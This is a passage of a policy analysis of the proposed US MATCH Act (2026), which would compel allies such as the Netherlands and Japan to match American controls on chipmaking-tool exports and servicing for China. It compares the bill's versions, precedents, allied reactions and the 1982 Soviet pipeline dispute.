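Japanese tools and servicing matter less individually because Chinese companies can replace more of them, but they affect more steps of production. The supply of Japanese components to Chinese toolmakers may matter more because it helps China build the replacements.

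South Korea's missing controls look minor by comparison, except possibly those on bonders. A licence rule for those machines would affect few companies, and it would be more useful now, while China's HBM production is still small, than after CXMT has bought the bonders it needs.

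## Compelling allies to match US restrictions

Regulating American companies cannot stop ASML from servicing advanced Chinese fabs. Washington can try to persuade the Dutch government to end this work, offer it something in return, or use American law to force ASML to stop. Only the third option could, in theory, work without Dutch consent, and the MATCH Act would commit the United States to it.

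### Persuasion, compensation and compulsion

Persuasion changes an ally's view of its own interests. For example, American officials might show the Dutch government intelligence that a Chinese fab makes chips for missiles. Compensation rewards the ally for restricting exports, perhaps with a lower tariff. Compulsion makes refusing worse for the ally, or bypasses its government and regulates its companies directly.

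An offer can be a threat. If Washington promised to keep Japanese toolmakers exempt from American licensing in return for a Japanese ban on servicing at advanced Chinese fabs, it would be compelling Japan to agree. The toolmakers already have the exemption, so Japan would gain nothing from the deal but would lose the exemption if it refused. An offer to cut an existing tariff on Japanese machines, by contrast, would be compensation.

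### How Washington has used its rules on foreign-made goods

Since 2020 the United States has applied its export rules to goods made in allied countries several times, usually exempting countries that adopted similar rules.

| Date | Foreign-made goods affected | Way out for allies |
|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | Chips made for Huawei with American technology | None |
| February 2022 | Many high-tech exports to Russia | Adopt similar controls |
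| October 2022 | Advanced chips for China, but not chipmaking tools | None for the chips |
| October 2023 | ASML's two older immersion models, for advanced Chinese fabs | Put the machines on a national control list |
| December 2024 | Many chipmaking tools for China | Exemption for 33 countries |

The Huawei rule quickly led TSMC, the company whose compliance mattered most, to stop taking new orders from Huawei. Huawei was then one of TSMC's largest customers, and Taiwan had passed no law requiring TSMC to stop. Huawei later got chips through intermediaries, but TSMC did not openly defy the rule.

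Offering an exemption to countries that adopted similar controls worked in the Russian case. Washington left South Korea off its first list of exempt countries in February 2022, so Korean companies faced having to ask for US permission to ship their own products. The Korean government agreed within about two weeks to adopt similar controls. But Washington was asking South Korea to restrict trade with a country that had just invaded its neighbour, and Russia was a much smaller market for Korean chips than China.

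The October 2023 rule is the nearest precedent for the MATCH Act. It removed the minimum threshold for American content in ASML's two older immersion models, so one American part was enough to require a licence. The requirement lapsed if the exporting country controlled the machines itself. When the Netherlands did so in 2024, its list of controlled machines matched the American list, but its licensing policy was different.

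In July 2024 Bloomberg reported that American officials had told allies they were considering using the foreign direct product rule if Tokyo Electron and ASML kept giving China access to advanced technology. The December 2024 rule exempted Japan, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and most of Europe. It did not exempt South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia or Israel, all of which have factories that make tools or parts for them.

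The United States exempted the 33 governments broadly because they had comparable controls or could be trusted to adopt them. They cannot all have matched the American rules already, since the list includes Iceland and Croatia, which make no critical tools, and the Dutch and Japanese rules had well-known gaps. The exemption also spared Washington a public fight with the Netherlands and Japan, whose help it most needed. American officials can withdraw the exemption by changing a regulation, but they have not done so.

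### The MATCH Act as introduced

Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Washington Republican, introduced the bill on 2 April 2026 with ten colleagues from both parties. As introduced, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) is much broader than a ban on selling immersion machines.

It covers any tool or component that American export law reaches or could reach, provided no "country of concern" makes a comparable product in high volume. The countries of concern are China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba. Some tools count automatically:

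- everything that already needs a licence to go to one of those countries
- every immersion DUV machine, however inaccurate its alignment
- tools that etch and fill the vertical wiring in stacked memory, which HBM needs
- cryogenic etching tools, which cut deep holes for flash memory at very low temperatures
- tools that deposit cobalt, a metal used in fine wiring

Allies would have to refuse licences for these tools to every Chinese-owned factory, including those that make chips for cars. The Dutch rule is narrower and lets officials decide case by case.

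A second, stricter set of controls applies to particular facilities and covers almost any item with American content or technology, not just the listed tools. The facilities include Chinese fabs that make advanced chips and any plant that SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Huawei or Hua Hong owns, controls or has ever owned. They also include Chinese toolmakers, which would lose the Japanese pumps and valves they now use in place of American ones.

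The definition extends to any company with a joint venture or joint research agreement with one of these firms, and it does not require the plant to be in China. Although Congress is very unlikely to have intended it, a literal reading could cover the European factories of STMicroelectronics, which has arranged for Hua Hong to make some of its chips.

Existing factories in China are excluded as long as their owner and its ultimate parent are headquartered elsewhere. That protects the Korean and Taiwanese plants. A new plant would not qualify, and an existing one would lose its protection if a Chinese company bought it.

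The bill defines servicing to include remote diagnosis, software updates, training and sharing good maintenance practice. Allies would have had to require licences for all of this and deny them. The ban on listed tools also covers servicing them anywhere in China, so ASML would have had to stop maintaining immersion machines in ordinary Chinese fabs as well as advanced ones. It is uncertain whether those machines could keep running without ASML.

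American officials would start negotiating the day the bill became law and have 150 days to get allies to agree. They would then either certify to Congress that every allied supplier country had adopted the controls or name those that had not. For the countries they named, they would have to issue regulations asserting American jurisdiction over the tools, either directly or by restricting what foreign companies may do with essential American components.

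Officials could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days. They would have to certify that an ally was taking "concrete, verifiable steps" and that the extension served national security "despite the risk" of further stockpiling. They would also have to tell Congress what they had done to prevent that stockpiling. Based on the estimates given earlier, the extension could allow Chinese buyers to import about ten more immersion machines.

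If an ally adopted the controls later, the bill says officials "may" release it from the American ones, but doesn't require them to. If officials then found that the ally had weakened its rules, the American controls would return within 60 days. The act would expire after five years.

### How the versions differ

Senator Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, introduced a companion bill, the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), on 13 April with co-sponsors from both parties, including the Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer. When the House Foreign Affairs Committee took up the House bill on 22 April, Baumgartner proposed replacing his own text with a milder version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026).

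| | House bill, 2 April | Senate bill, 13 April | House substitute, 22 April |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Time for allies to act** | 150 days | 150 days | 240 days |
| **Possible extension** | 90 days | 90 days | 60 days |
| **Licences for listed tools** | Denied | Denied | Presumption of denial |
| **Licences for servicing** | Denied | Denied | Required, with no policy of denial |
| **Partners of Huawei and others** | Covered | Covered | Not covered as such |
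| **Expiry** | Five years | None | Five years |

If the substitute became law on 31 December 2026, allies would have until 28 August 2027, or 27 October with the extension. Under the original bill, the deadline would have been 30 May 2027.

The change on servicing is probably the most important. Under the substitute, ASML would need a licence to maintain machines at an advanced Chinese fab, but American or Dutch officials could approve every application. The text requires the United States and its allies to review such applications by the same standard. They could meet that requirement by all refusing or by all approving, and approval would let American companies back into fabs they had to leave in 2022.

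The substitute still seems to cover every immersion machine, because it cites an entry in the American control list and apparently removes that entry's alignment limit. It also requires officials to review the list of tools every year and drops the original wording that froze the comparison with Chinese products at the date of enactment. If Chinese etching machines became as good as Lam Research's, officials could remove some kinds of etching machine from the list, but others would stay on it automatically.

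The Senate bill sets a much more exact test. Chinese toolmakers must be able to meet 75% of demand from the countries of concern with a tool that chipmakers elsewhere would use just as readily. If Chinese fabs bought 200 cleaning machines of a certain kind each year, Chinese companies would have to be able to supply 150 that TSMC or Intel would willingly install. Few Chinese tools would pass this test today, so the bill could restrict many products in which Chinese companies are already gaining market share.

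The House and Senate texts also differ in what happens if an administration does nothing. Under the House versions, American controls take effect unless officials certify that all allies have complied. Under the Senate bill, they take effect only after officials certify that a particular country has refused, that diplomacy has failed and that delay would harm national security. Officials who missed the Senate bill's deadline for certification would be breaking the law, but ASML could carry on as before. The House texts are not easy to enforce in court either, because they keep a provision of the 2018 export control act that shields such decisions from most lawsuits.

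The substitute added some protection for American toolmakers. One clause states that nothing in the act directs officials to adopt unilateral controls that allies do not match in practice. That clause is hard to reconcile with another that orders officials to restrict American tools within 240 days, whether or not allies have acted.

### The defence bill

The House Foreign Affairs Committee announced on 22 April that it had advanced the MATCH Act (*Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act*, 2026). Supporters then tried to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. On 15 July, Senator Banks' office posted a press report that a package of amendments to the Senate's version would include the MATCH Act and two bills on AI chips (*Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026). A week later the House passed its version by 219 votes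 to 206, while the Senate's was still stalled, according to MeriTalk.

Semafor reported on 27 August that the White House was among the opponents. That day, three conservative groups wrote to House leaders in support of the bills, arguing in a letter published by American Compass that China was exploiting gaps in the controls on tools. The White House's opposition helps explain why supporters want a statute. The president could already withdraw the allied exemption by regulation, so the MATCH Act would mainly serve to require him to do so.

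On the morning of 8 December, it was still unclear whether the MATCH Act would be delayed. IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, thought the proposal was too broad and expected it to be postponed to the next year if Congress could not amend it in time. Later that day, a senior House Republican released the final bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), which included a version of the MATCH Act.

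McGuire, the former official who wants tighter controls, told Reuters that this version was softer than the original but would still ban the use of American technology in exports of several critical advanced tools that China can now buy (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). "Several" suggests a shorter list than the one in April. According to Korean press accounts, this version covers chip-bonding machines and exempts existing foreign-owned plants.

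As of 8 December, the House could vote on the defence bill as soon as that week. The Senate would also have to pass it and the president would have to sign it. A president who dislikes the MATCH Act would have to veto the whole bill to stop it.

### Reactions

The Dutch government has objected most loudly. It formally rejected the proposal in November, citing sovereignty and economic risk, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). Prime Minister Rob Jetten and Trade Minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma have promised to do "everything in their power" to get it scrapped. Sjoerdsma was due in Washington on 9 and 10 December for talks on the proposal. In the first week of December, EU Trade Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič said allies must agree on export restrictions through consultation and should not impose them on each other.

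According to the Global Times, ASML has called American restrictions on its DUV sales counterproductive. In October, IO+ estimated that up to $9 billion in sales was at risk. That is close to ASML's total sales in China, so the estimate fits the bill as introduced better than a softened version. The estimate also does not account for machines that ASML could sell to other customers while tools are scarce.

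Canon, Nikon and Tokyo Electron could lose sales too, but Japan's government appears to have said much less in public than the Dutch government has. It may prefer to negotiate quietly because it is already asking Washington for help with Chinese mineral restrictions.

American toolmakers have mixed interests. According to Bloomberg, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA were telling US officials in 2024 that American policy was backfiring because foreign competitors could take the sales they lost. That disadvantage would end if allies matched the US rules. But the April bills would also have stopped the American companies from selling many tools to older Chinese fabs, which are a large part of their remaining business in China.

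In July, Beijing denounced the plan to add the three chip bills to the defence bill, calling it a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

### What the EU could do

The Dutch and European statements of early December, as IO+ reports them, threaten no particular counter-measure. The EU has two laws that would fit.

The older is the blocking statute of 1996, which the EU adopted against American sanctions on Cuba, Iran and Libya. It forbids European companies from complying with the foreign laws on its list and lets them sue for damages those laws cause. The European Commission could add the MATCH Act to the list unless the member states or the European Parliament objected. ASML could then no longer comply with both European law and the American ban on serving Chinese customers.

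The EU's blocking statute has a poor record of stopping European companies from complying with US sanctions. In 2018 the Commission extended it to cover the sanctions that the United States was restoring on Iran, but Total, Siemens and Maersk still wound down their Iranian business because access to American banks and customers was worth far more to them. A company can also ask the Commission for permission to comply, or say that it left for commercial reasons.

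The other law is the Anti-Coercion Instrument. The MATCH Act fits its definition of coercion more clearly than China's ban on Nexperia exports did, because the bill specifies the policy allies must adopt and sets a deadline. But a response would need the votes of member states, many of which rely on the United States for defence and few of which sell chipmaking tools.

The Dutch government could also respond without passing a new law. It could stop helping American investigators trace shipments, or refuse to join the next round of controls. In theory it could slow exports of EUV machines to American fabs, but that would hurt ASML and some of its best customers.

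### The case for compulsion

Supporters of compelling allies argue that the US has given diplomacy enough time and that allied chipmaking tools require American technology. They expect allies to comply, and they doubt that toolmakers could later remove the American parts.

The first claim is partly true. Almost four years after the understanding of January 2023, ASML and Tokyo Electron were still servicing tools in advanced Chinese fabs. But the Netherlands and Japan both widened their controls in 2024 and 2025, so diplomacy produced results, though slowly. Washington has barely tried compensation. The Senate bill calls an agreement that includes "positive incentives" the "best and most sustainable path" but provides no money for them.

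The claim about American technology is strong legally, because the rule on chips inside tools covers nearly every foreign machine. Physical dependence on American technology is less complete, since ASML can use Japanese lasers in its DUV machines. American fabs also depend on ASML.

This matters for whether companies would obey. Let C be the sales a company loses by obeying the American rule, L the sales it would lose if Washington punished it for disobeying, and p the chance of punishment. On sales alone, defiance pays when

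p × L < C

ASML expects sales of about €44.5 billion in 2026, including about €9 billion in China. If other customers replaced two-thirds of the lost Chinese sales, obeying the US restrictions would cost ASML €3 billion in sales. The table shows how unlikely punishment would have to be for ASML to be better off financially by defying them.

| Cost of obeying | If punishment costs all sales | If it costs a quarter of sales |
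|---|---|---|
| €9 billion | Below 20% | Below 81% |
| €3 billion | Below 7% | Below 27% |

A threat to cut ASML off completely would be overwhelming if ASML believed it, but it might not, because carrying it out would deprive American fabs of machines. American law can also punish individuals, with up to 20 years in prison for wilful violations. The House substitute would have officials write to toolmakers' chief executives to explain the penalties. Few managers would risk prison for a Chinese order, especially during a tool shortage. ASML and Tokyo Electron would very probably stop selling the banned machines if their own governments let them.

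Governments are harder to predict. Some may privately welcome American pressure, because they can tell Beijing they had no choice. ChinaTalk gives this some support, since it thinks Japan and the Netherlands tacitly accept American action against diversion through other countries. But the Dutch objections to the MATCH Act look sincere. A government that feels overruled may do the minimum, and the United States would have trouble policing servicing without Dutch help, because a Chinese technician replacing a part is harder to detect than a lithography machine arriving in Shanghai.

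Toolmakers would need years to remove American parts, and the rule on chips inside tools would probably still cover the redesigned machines. The European manufacturer Thales Alenia Space tried a similar redesign after the United States put commercial satellites under its arms export rules in 1999. It sold satellites that it advertised as free of restricted American parts, and China launched several of them. The company dropped the line after American officials found that some components were restricted, but the line had kept China supplied for years. Chipmaking tools are more complicated than satellites, so redesigning them should take longer. Toolmakers have a stronger incentive to choose non-American suppliers for their next generation of machines, and American component makers would lose that business even if the law still covered the finished tool.

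### The Soviet gas pipeline

The United States tried to compel its allies on a large scale in 1982. The Soviet Union was building a pipeline about 4,500 kilometres long to carry Siberian gas to Western Europe. European companies had contracts to supply turbines to pump the gas, using rotors designed by General Electric. After Poland's communist government declared martial law in December 1981, President Reagan barred American companies from supplying oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union. In June 1982 he extended the ban to their foreign subsidiaries and to foreign companies that used American technology under licence, even for contracts they had already signed.

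European governments told their companies to deliver. Britain used a 1980 law to forbid several firms, including the turbine maker John Brown, from complying with the American order. France ordered Dresser France, a subsidiary of a Texas company, to ship its compressors, and the subsidiary shipped them in August. Washington cut off Dresser France and several other European companies from American oil and gas equipment and technology. In September a court in The Hague ruled that the American ban did not excuse a Dutch subsidiary of an American company from delivering seismic equipment bound for the Soviet Union.

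Reagan lifted the sanctions on 13 November 1982, less than five months after extending them. Gas reached Western Europe in 1984, roughly on schedule.

The dispute is evidence against the assumption that companies will obey Washington whenever they depend on American technology. The companies involved did depend on it, but they defied Washington because their own governments ordered them to. In 2018, by contrast, the EU only forbade companies to comply with the US sanctions on Iran and seldom enforced the ban, and companies obeyed Washington. ASML's response may therefore depend more on what the Dutch government orders it to do than on how many American parts its machines contain.

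Reagan had ended an embargo on American grain sales to the Soviet Union in 1981, and European leaders complained that he was asking their companies for sacrifices he would not ask of American farmers. Dutch ministers can make a similar complaint, because the US lets Nvidia sell some chips to China while asking Dutch toolmakers to limit their sales there.

In other ways Washington is better placed now than it was in 1982. Western Europe wanted the Soviet gas, whereas the Netherlands has only sales to lose. Chinese fabs need parts and upgrades for as long as they operate, while the pipeline was a single project whose suppliers already had some of the rotors they needed. European governments also saw the 1982 sanctions as economic warfare, but the Dutch government accepts that some chipmaking tools are a security risk and licenses them for that reason. It has also shown no sign of ordering ASML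 to sell to China.

When Reagan lifted the sanctions, he announced that the allies had agreed to study tighter controls on strategic technology, though France denied being party to any deal. CoCom strengthened its controls over the next few years. The sanctions may have helped, but the allies cooperated only after Washington had lifted them. In 1985 Congress limited the president's power to use foreign-policy export controls to break contracts that companies had already signed.
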